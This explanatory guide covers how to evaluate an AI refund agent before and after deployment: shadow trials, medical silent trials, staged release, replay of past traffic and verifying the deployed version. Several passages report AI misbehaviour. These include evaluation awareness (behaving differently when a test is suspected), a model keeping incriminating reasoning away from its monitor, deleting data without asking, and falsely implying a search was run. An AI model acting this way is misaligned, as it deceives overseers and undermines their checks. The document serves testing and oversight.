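2. The retailer's website copies each customer message to the agent as staff receive it.
3. The agent looks up orders and payments through an account that can't change anything. A gateway logs and stops every call that would pay money, send an email or alter a record.
4. The gateway saves the agent's proposed decision, with the amount and the time. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more freedom in steps, advises saving predictions at decision time and not reconstructing them from logs.
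5. The retailer compares each proposal with what staff did.

The block on payments has to be enforced outside the agent, because a model can ignore an instruction not to pay. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, recommends keeping credentials where the model can't reach them.

The agent may also see what staff decided if it looks up an order too late. An hour after the conversation, for example, the ledger may already show the refund they paid.

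### Where the conversation stops being real

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The employee refunds $60 at once, but the agent in shadow asks for a photograph. The customer never sees that request and replies "thanks" to the refund. That makes no sense as a reply to the agent, so the run can't usefully continue.

Blocked actions cause the same problem. If the agent tries to cancel a replacement lamp before refunding the first one, the gateway blocks the cancellation. When the agent next checks the order, the replacement is still on its way, so the agent's later actions respond to a situation that would not exist in production.

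Long conversations are the least likely to reach their end in shadow. Suppose each of the agent's messages has an 80% chance of being close enough to the employee's for the customer's real reply to fit. In a conversation with five agent messages, four replies must fit, so 41% of such conversations (0.8^4) reach their end. With ten messages, 13% do. The conversations that reach their end are also those in which the agent behaved most like the staff, so they are weak evidence about what happens when it behaves differently.

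The retailer can restart the agent at every turn, giving it the real conversation so far and recording only its next step. This uses all the traffic. But each step starts from a position a competent employee created, so the test never shows whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

How much of an agent's run a shadow trial can test depends on how long the agent works alone. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) that 68% of the production agents they studied ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. A shadow trial can test a good part of a run that short, but much less of one that lasts a day unattended.

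Several remedies recover some of what the block cuts off.

| Remedy | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Lookups of real orders, and the first decision | Everything after the first blocked action |
| A sandbox copy with simulated customers | Whole conversations, including the agent's later steps | How real customers reply, and faults in the real payment system |
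| Writes to duplicate objects | Whether payments, retries and permissions work | How real customers reply |
| Approval by staff | Real customers, and real payments once a person agrees | How the agent does when nobody checks it |

Read-only tools are enough if the retailer mainly doubts the agent's judgment. GitHub recommends testing on duplicates when the doubt is about whether the agent makes changes correctly. The retailer could copy each order into a test account at its payment company and let the agent refund the copy. If the agent paid the refund twice, both payments would appear on the copied order, whereas a gateway that blocks the first call may never reveal the fault.

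Simulated customers can answer the agent's questions, but they don't write like real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested support agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, using a language model to play the customers and mocked tools that returned invented results. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of one agent, but its failure score for the worst was 12 points away from the real one. This is accurate enough to help choose which version to try next, but far too rough to test a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000. The researchers also note that mocked tools leave the bank's own systems, delays and side effects untested.

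### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have more published experience with shadow deployment, which they call a silent trial, than retailers do. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, define this as a frozen AI system running on live clinical data while clinicians can't see its predictions. They cite a recent review that identified 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announces a review its researchers led, reports huge variation in how hospitals run these trials and no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with no clinical value.

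A silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto revealed a failure that testing on held-out data had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 523 kidneys from new patients between August and December 2020, the model scored 0.50 and, at the threshold the team had chosen, flagged every kidney.

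The main cause of the lower score was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected a difference in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of them had the problem on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. No one reviewing the model's original results could have found the format mismatch, because it arose only when the model was connected to the clinic.

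Kwong and colleagues had found the fix by experimenting on the trial data, so the 0.85 score did not come from an independent test. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92.

Most drops in performance are probably smaller. *From prediction to practice* reports that the AUROC of a model predicting which patients would miss MRI appointments fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 during a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments. The model relied most on the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with no recorded reason had fallen from about 14% to about 6%.

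*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a language-model agent that read cancer patients' notes and recorded side effects of immunotherapy. On past notes, the agent had an F1 score of 0.92 (1 is perfect) for detecting current side effects. On 884 new notes processed from May to July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because the live scores also cover the cause of each side effect and how certain the doctor was, but the researchers consider the decline real and attribute it to newer note templates and a wider mix of cases. The trial is little help with the refund agent's hardest problem because this agent only reads and labels, so there were no actions to block and no customers waiting for an answer.

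### Approval by staff in Utah

In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The agent acts rather than running in shadow, but according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a licensed physician has to approve every renewal in the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

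The 97% figure is biased upward because second physicians saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the system, so their opinions could only raise the rate. A fair test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

The State of Utah adds that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a better standard than perfect agreement, but the physicians knew the system's recommendations because their job was to approve or reject them, and this knowledge can raise agreement considerably. In a study by Gallifant and colleagues, research staff graded side effects. When they worked unaided, their agreement was poor, at 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on another (1 is perfect). When they saw the agent's suggestions, agreement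 rose above 0.8. Accuracy improved much less, and the researchers warn that people may have been accepting suggestions without enough scrutiny.

Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems describes a second phase of 1,000 patients in which physicians review every renewal afterward, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases. If 10% means about 100 cases, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above 3%.

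### Two weeks at the retailer

In two weeks, customers open about 93,000 conversations with the retailer. Suppose 18,000 of them include a refund request. In 3,000 of those, the agent diverges from the real conversation before it reaches a decision. In the other 15,000, the agent and the staff make the same decision 14,100 times (94%) and different ones 900 times.

The 900 disagreements aren't necessarily the agent's errors. Employees sometimes misread orders, apply last year's policy or give refunds to end an argument. Some also know things the agent doesn't, such as what a manager promised by phone. Even a later correction can be wrong, since an automatic process may have made it. GitHub advises recording who or what made each correction and whether that source can be trusted.

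The retailer therefore has reviewers grade a random sample of 300 disagreements and 500 agreements. For each case, they see the order records and the two decisions. The decisions appear in random order and without their original wording, which would often reveal which decision was the agent's.

| Reviewers' verdict | Cases in the sample | Estimate for the two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: only the agent was right | 130 | 390 |
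| Disagreement: only the staff were right | 115 | 345 |
| Disagreement: both were wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Disagreement: the policy allows either | 35 | 105 |
| Agreement: both were wrong | 2 | 56 |

The agent was wrong in about 345 + 60 + 56 = 461 cases, or 3.1% of the 15,000. The staff were wrong in about 506, or 3.4%, and the difference is too small to show which is more accurate. Treating staff decisions as correct would have nearly doubled the agent's apparent error rate. It would also have hidden the 56 shared mistakes, which are a particular risk if the vendor trained the agent on past staff decisions.

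461 wrong decisions in 93,000 conversations is about 5 per 1,000, even if the agent made no other mistakes. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 400 and 600, at least four times the number the vendor claims. The retailer could reasonably want an agent that does as well as its staff, but it shouldn't pay the price of an agent five times better than this one.

The retailer should report the 3,000 unfinished requests on a separate line in the results. They are the cases where the agent did something the staff didn't, and the retailer knows least about them.

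### A written rule for going live

The retailer should write its launch rule before the trial starts, when nobody yet knows which thresholds the agent will miss. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which proposes a protocol for deploying software that routes tasks between models, also recommends setting the criteria before testing and breaking results down by type of work. The retailer's rule might require all of the following:

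- The estimated rate of wrong refunds is below 1 per 1,000 conversations, and the upper end of its 95% range is below 2 per 1,000.
- Gift cards, split shipments and orders over $500 each meet a limit of their own.
- Fewer than 10% of refund requests end unfinished.
- The agent never tries to pay a card other than the one the customer used.
- 95% of the agent's replies arrive within 10 seconds.

The agent above fails on the first and third conditions. Suppose the vendor traces most of the errors to gift cards and fixes the fault. The retailer then runs the agent in shadow for another two weeks on new traffic, as Kwong and colleagues did with new patients, and this time the agent passes.

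### Limited live release

An agent that passes a shadow trial can then serve a small share of real customers. Only live use can show how customers answer the agent's questions, or whether fraudsters find a phrase that tricks it and share that phrase with others.

The retailer might begin by having the agent serve a random 1% of its customers for a month, about 2,000 conversations, and comparing the results with those of customers whom staff served in the same weeks. Choosing customers instead of conversations keeps a person who returns within 7 days in the same group. Nubank tested its agents live in a similar way, although its self-service rate is closer to a containment rate than to the retailer's definition of a resolution.

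During that month, staff check every refund and refusal before it takes effect. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, calls this "trial" mode and puts it between shadow and production. Staff who have approved hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them closely. The retailer can measure this by inserting proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

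Next, the agent might issue refunds under $50 without approval, first for 5% of customers and then for 25%. The payment system should cap the total the agent can pay each day, so that an overnight fault has a known maximum cost.

Stop conditions need numerical thresholds. At the claimed rate, the first 2,000 conversations should produce about two wrong decisions. If the retailer stops the release at the sixth, an agent that just meets the claim has less than a 2% chance of being stopped by mistake, while one that makes five wrong decisions per 1,000 conversations has a 93% chance of being stopped. Some events should stop the release immediately, such as a payment to the wrong person or a run missing from the logs.

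Stopping means rolling back to the old arrangement. The retailer, not the vendor, should control the switch that sends new conversations to staff. Rollback also has to cancel pending refunds, though it cannot recover money already paid. Half-finished conversations have to pass to a person who can see what the agent promised. A rehearsal before launch will show whether the rollback works and whether enough trained staff remain to take the traffic.

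*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow after release when its unsupported actions increase or monitoring coverage changes, and keeping it there until new tests justify another release.

### How a vendor can game the trial

A vendor can hide human help more easily in shadow than in production, because no customer is waiting. Its staff could spend an hour correcting the agent's decisions before sending them. The gateway should accept only decisions that arrive within the time limit for live service, and the retailer should mirror all traffic from its busiest hours, when a small team couldn't correct decisions fast enough. Reply times that lengthen with traffic are a warning sign of human involvement.

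A vendor can run a stronger model during the trial and a cheaper one afterward. Recording the model's name and version with every run, as Campanella and colleagues' software does, catches honest mistakes, but detecting a deliberate swap requires technical checks that the tested system is the one in use. A jump in error rates between the shadow trial and the live release is a reason to suspect a swap, as are replies that suddenly become faster or shorter.

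Tuning the agent on the trial's traffic is easier to defend, because one purpose of the trial is to find and fix faults. In Utah, a Doctronic founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its refusals too cautious. Results from before such a change describe an older version of the agent. The retailer should withhold staff decisions and grades from the vendor until the trial ends, and any change to the agent should restart the two weeks. If the score improves steadily while the agent is supposed to be frozen, that suggests someone is adjusting it.

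The vendor may offer to start with an easy queue, such as weekday chats about late parcels. If so, the mirrored conversations will contain fewer refund requests and cheaper orders than the retailer's traffic overall, and staff will have closed them faster. The retailer avoids this problem by copying messages in all queues from its own website.

A vendor can also apply the label to a test that reruns past requests. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* describes its comparison on 493 hospital admissions as "retrospective shadow-mode", but a sales document might leave out "retrospective". Such a test has its uses, but it wouldn't have exposed the file format problem in Toronto. The retailer should ask when each request arrived and when the agent answered it.

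The retailer should put the trial's dates and permitted exclusions in writing before the first day, because a vendor that sees daily results can propose to finish after a good week or extend the trial after a bad one. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a 26-day shadow test of software that monitors an agent. Before reading the data, the researchers fixed the rules for excluding days, and they disclosed a false alarm from just before the official start. If the vendor later wants to drop a day because of an outage, the retailer can calculate the result with and without that day.

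## Replaying past traffic through a new version

An agent that passes its shadow trial soon changes. Suppose that in June the vendor wants to move the refund agent to a newer model. Running another two-week shadow trial for every such update would delay each one, and staff now answer too few conversations to provide a good comparison. But the retailer has months of complete run records, so it can run a replay, in which it gives recorded requests to the new version and examines what it does. This can take a day instead of two weeks.

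The retailer could draw 6,000 past refund requests at random, cut each record just before the agent's decision, and let the old and new versions continue from there. Suppose they decide differently in 240 cases. Reviewers need to read only those 240 to measure how the update changes the error rate. If only the new version is right in 90 of them and only the old version is right in 60, the update prevents a net 30 wrong decisions, or 5 per 1,000 refund requests. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 1 and 9 per 1,000. Some of the 240 differences come from randomness in the agents' output, and comparing two replays of the old version shows roughly how many.

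A replay normally tests one step of each conversation because, as in a shadow trial, the customer's recorded reply may no longer fit once the new version does something different from the old one.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tested how well replay predicts a model's behavior after release. It calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Their procedure has five steps:

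1. **Sample past conversations.** The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next response.** The new model answers the message in place of the old one.
3. **Search for new failures.** An automated audit looks through the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
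4. **Freeze the forecast.** The researchers fix a model grader for each kind of misbehavior. The rate at which it flags the replayed responses is the forecast for production.
5. **Compare with production.** After release, the same graders go over real responses. The researchers check whether they missed any kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how far off each forecast was.

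The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance. For the earlier models, they worked out afterward what replay would have predicted.

Replay predicted the direction of change in production rates more often than Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from past prompts that had made models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties: the test found no extremist content from any of the models, so it couldn't predict a change. Replay's lead narrows without those three cases (9 of 10 against 7 of 10) and when smaller changes are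 included (20 of 27 against 16 of 27).

Replay also predicts how often failures will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 responses, the true rate might typically be about 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay had no overall advantage over the simplest possible forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was closer to the truth in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a buyer can't use replay only where it works best. The retailer can reasonably treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate before accepting an update, but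 it should give little weight to a small one.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the production rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

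Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the third step works. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that their audit would have found it before that model's release. They call this evidence limited because it covers one relatively common behavior.

### Mismatched environments

A replay forecast can go wrong because customers start sending different requests, or because the replay setup differs from the production system. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in production. The model and the mix of requests were the same as in production, so any remaining differences came from the setup or from chance.

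The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the production software. They have since fixed this, but they don't report new forecasts that would show how much the fix helped.

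The retailer can run the same check before every update by replaying the old version on requests it recently handled. Suppose the old version refused 8% of refund requests in production but refuses 14% of the same requests in replay. Perhaps the delivery company has deleted its older tracking data, so the agent can no longer confirm that parcels went missing. The retailer needs to fix this before drawing any conclusion about the new version.

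### Simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents because the systems their tools use have changed since the traffic was recorded. If the new version looks up a March order in June, it will find the refund that the old version already paid. If its payment tool is live, it may pay the customer again.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having a second language model simulate the tools, making up the result of each call. They used roughly 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids, each with a rough equivalent for refunds.

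| Aid in the coding study | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The original run, so that a repeated call can get the same result | What the order lookup returned in March |
| The code as it stood at the time, in a sealed-off copy where commands can run | A snapshot of the order database and returns policy from that day |
| A database of past tool calls and their results | Past responses from the payment system, including timeouts |
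| Read-only access to network services | Lookups in the delivery company's tracking system |

To test realism, the researchers showed another model, the discriminator, the real ending and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

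This result is impressive, but it may somewhat overstate how well the simulator performs, because the researchers spent eight rounds improving its instructions against this discriminator, though they also strengthened the discriminator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay with a newer model and a different discriminator, in which the simulated ending won 42.6% of the time.

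A realistic result can also be wrong. If the simulator reports "refund of $60 succeeded" for an order that somebody has already refunded, the double payment goes unnoticed. The original run helps least when the new version takes a different path, which is when the retailer most needs an accurate result. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs provided better evidence, producing rates of misbehavior similar to those in production. For refunds, the retailer should run payments against a copy of its database, where a second refund would appear, and simulate only the systems it can't copy.

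### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If the refund agent follows the returns policy more carefully when it suspects a test, those tests will understate its error rate.

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read that model's conversations and classify each one as real use or a test. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, which included math exams, coding problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

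These figures show that a model asked to look for tests can't easily tell replayed conversations from real ones. The copies only sorted finished transcripts and didn't assess whether suspicion had changed the model's actions, so the figures don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves the same way in both. Results from traditional evaluations may still be accurate, since a model can recognize a math exam and still answer as well as it can.

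A second measure, closer to behavior, uses the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. A monitoring model searched this reasoning for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions. The monitor found such statements in 26.8% of runs in one set of tests for deceptive behavior, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. It also rated the statements as influencing GPT-5.2's decisions more in those tests than in replay. However, the monitor can detect only what GPT-5.2 writes down.

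The close match may not hold for newer models working as agents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mix of models, so Astra may simply show evaluation awareness more often in real use too.

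OpenAI used this replay as launch evidence. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. The gap grew slightly when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model said it suspected a test, so stated suspicion doesn't seem to explain it. However, the monitor that raised the flags relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better behavior. The retailer can avoid this problem by grading the refund agent on its tool calls and their effect on the copied database.

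The retailer can also remove clues that the traffic is a replay. For example, it should set the clock back so that the agent doesn't see a June date while a customer complains about a parcel due "tomorrow, March 9".

### WildChat and outside evaluators

OpenAI's staff ran the study on the company's private traffic, so no outsider can repeat it. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software. A refund agent built on an OpenAI model would send that last kind of request. In the study's favor, the researchers published results that hurt their case, including the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the old rate.

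Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish the anonymized text. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

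Replaying past traffic works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. This is unsurprising, because about 67% of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

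Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behavior, as opposed to forbidden content, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge it may have favored OpenAI's models. They could check their forecasts against production only for OpenAI's own models, so the accuracy of WildChat-based forecasts for other companies' models is unknown. Regulators or journalists could use WildChat for a rough comparison of chatbots, but to test refund agents they would need a public collection of refund conversations with matching order records, and at least one retailer willing to check the forecasts against its own production traffic.

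### Blind spots in old logs

The retailer's own logs represent its customers far better than WildChat does, but they record only the consequences of what the old version did. Suppose the old version offered an exchange in 1% of refund requests and the new version does so in 20%. Replay would show this increase, but not how customers respond to the offer or how often the exchange goes wrong, because the logs contain so few examples. If the old version never offered exchanges, the logs would contain no examples, however many years they covered.

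Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps audit blind spots. They propose filling them with probes, which are extra trial runs that steer toward situations and actions that will be common for the new agent but are rare in the logs. To choose the probes, they calculate how poorly the available data match the new agent's behavior:

mismatch = sum, over every combination of situation and action, of (its share of the new agent's behavior)² / (its share of the data)

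The mismatch is 1 for a perfect match and grows without limit as the share of the data covering something the new agent does approaches zero. If the retailer divides requests only into exchanges and everything else, the mismatch is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 = 4.65. If it then adds 1,000 exchange probes to 10,000 logged requests, exchanges make up 10% of the data, and the mismatch falls to 0.2²/0.10 + 0.8²/0.90 = 1.11.

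Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the performance estimate has an upper bound proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs. In this example, the 1,000 probes lower that bound by 78%, while another 1,000 logs from the old version would lower it by 9%.

The auditor doesn't know all these shares at the start, so the method works in rounds. After each round of probes, the auditor updates the estimates and aims the next round at whatever the data still cover poorly. The final calculation gives more weight to runs that are underrepresented in the data, much as the retailer weights its separate samples of expensive and ordinary orders.

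The probes helped most when the auditor could run only a few trials. In a simple grid-navigation task, the mean squared error was 8.8 using 100 old runs alone. Adding five ordinary runs of the new agent reduced it to 0.74, and adding five probes reduced it to 0.085. With 200 extra runs, both approaches were almost exact. In a driving simulator using recorded traffic from the robotaxi company Waymo, adding 50 probes to 1,000 old runs cut the typical error by 70%, while adding 50 ordinary runs cut it by 39%. Ordinary runs did slightly better in one of the seven driving comparisons.

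None of these experiments used a language-model agent. The method assumes that the auditor knows how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation, and that the actions come from a short list. A refund agent, however, can write any sentence. The method also estimates average performance, so it isn't designed to find rare disasters.

The retailer can still use a cruder form of the idea. It sorts decisions into a few types, such as refunds, refusals, exchanges, photo requests and handoffs to staff, and counts how often each version chooses each type in replay. It then concentrates its sandbox tests and staff-approved live trials on the types the new version chooses more often.

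### Registering the forecast

A vendor that runs the replay can choose a period that makes the new version look good. In the OpenAI study, a failure rate typically varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 traffic to test GPT-5.5, it warned that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time. The retailer should therefore set the period by a fixed rule, such as the last four full weeks before the vendor delivers the update. A period that ends months before the update is a warning sign, as is one whose timing relative to the update changes between releases. If the vendor has already chosen the period, the retailer can ask for a second replay using traffic from a different month.

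A vendor can also revise its forecast once production results start to arrive. The remedy is to register the forecast in advance with somebody who records the date and keeps every version. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-5.4, and the dates matter because they registered forecasts twice. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and a new set on April 20, after improving the replay software. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the production results until April 21.

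The original forecasts were better on average than those from Challenging Prompts, but if the two methods were equally good, there would be a 13% chance of an advantage at least that large. For the revised forecasts, the chance was 0.6%. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and the figure rose to 4.7%. They say this final result should not count as confirmation. Nothing suggests that the researchers cheated, but OpenAI's public summary says only that the team "pre-registered" its predictions. It doesn't mention that the scored forecasts came after the release.

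A vendor can even more easily report only the favorable categories. With OpenAI's results, a vendor could report that replay beat the old rate in 8 of 11 categories and leave out the other 9. OpenAI published all 20, and its registered tests covered every category to which each comparison applied. The retailer should be suspicious if the list of categories gets shorter from one release to the next, or if the vendor adds a cutoff such as "changes of at least 1.5 times" only after seeing the results.

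For the refund agent, the vendor should file the following with the retailer and an outsider before each update:

- the exact version, the replay period and the rule for drawing past requests
- every category of failure, with its definition and grader
- a forecast rate and range for each category
- the dates for the comparison with production (OpenAI used the second and third weeks after release)
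- the scoring method, including a comparison with the assumption that nothing changes

The vendor may correct its forecast later, but the retailer scores the forecast on file at release and reports any correction separately. Suppose the vendor predicts 2 to 4 wrong refunds per 1,000 refund requests, and a sampling audit after release finds 9. The retailer can then replay its own production requests through the new version. If the replay again gives about 3, the replay environment is probably at fault. If it gives 9, the requests have probably changed since the vendor made its forecast.

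## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the group sold about 590,000 such vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. The software fully turned on the emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists the signals the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These follow a predictable pattern in the official laboratory test.

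The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned the study that exposed the software because it had found high diesel emissions in Europe and suspected that European tests were too lenient. West Virginia University tested three European diesels in the United States. The two Volkswagens passed on a laboratory treadmill. On the road between Southern California and Seattle, with sensors attached, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on average, so road driving alone didn't explain the difference.

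A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, in addition to the standard tests. The retailer buying the refund agent needs the same option. If the vendor can tell which conversations are tests, good results on those conversations are weak evidence about the others, so some tests have to look like ordinary customer conversations. The retailer also needs a record of exactly what it tested, because even an honest vendor can change an agent without realizing how much the change matters.

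### What counts as the same agent

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had reduced how much the model reasons by default, introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction limiting the length of its replies. The model service that other companies build on was unaffected, so a check of the model's identity would probably have found nothing wrong.

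The retailer's definition of "the same agent" should therefore cover:

- the model version, its host, its numerical precision, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the instructions, including the returns policy
- the tools and the data they can reach
- permissions, such as the largest refund the agent can pay without approval
- filters that block or rewrite messages
- human help, including which steps people perform and at what hours

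For each release, the vendor computes a hash of every file on this list, puts the hashes in one document with a release number, and digitally signs the document. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each run record includes the release number. If another company hosts the model, the vendor can't hash the model and has to record the host's version identifier instead.

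The signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be false, but the retailer could then use the signed record as evidence in a contract dispute.

The contract should also specify which changes void earlier evidence.

| Change | Results that no longer apply | Check before full release |
|---|---|---|
| New model, host or precision | All error rates | Replay, then a limited live release |
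| Instructions or returns policy | Rates for every decision the text could affect | Replay |
| New or altered tool | Rates for runs that use it | Tests on a copy of the database |
| Wider permissions, such as refunds up to $500 instead of $50 | Rates for the newly permitted refunds | Staff approval of those refunds |
| Altered filter | Rates of wrong refusals and handoffs | Replay, with a count of newly blocked messages |
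| Less human help | All error rates, if people were correcting decisions | A new shadow trial without the help |

If a vendor asks to exempt minor wording changes from retesting, Anthropic's experience is a reason to refuse. The instruction that set its length limit was two sentences long and had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Small changes also add up, so the retailer should compare each release with both the previous one and the last one it fully tested. Urgent security fixes are a fair exception. The vendor can install them at once and test afterward, perhaps with a lower refund limit in the meantime.

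### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it sells, such as a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. To detect this, an auditor can send the same questions to the service and to a trusted reference copy, then compare the distributions of answers. The auditor can run the reference copy if the developer has published the model. If the model is closed and the auditor is checking a reseller, the developer's own service can act as the reference.

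Comparing single answers doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several services and to local copies of the same models. The answers never matched exactly. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could change the reply. Benchmark scores barely differed between models and their quantized copies. For example, one large model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

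Cai and colleagues also tried model equality testing, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin. It defines the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which they have the same piece of text, and then calculates:

difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

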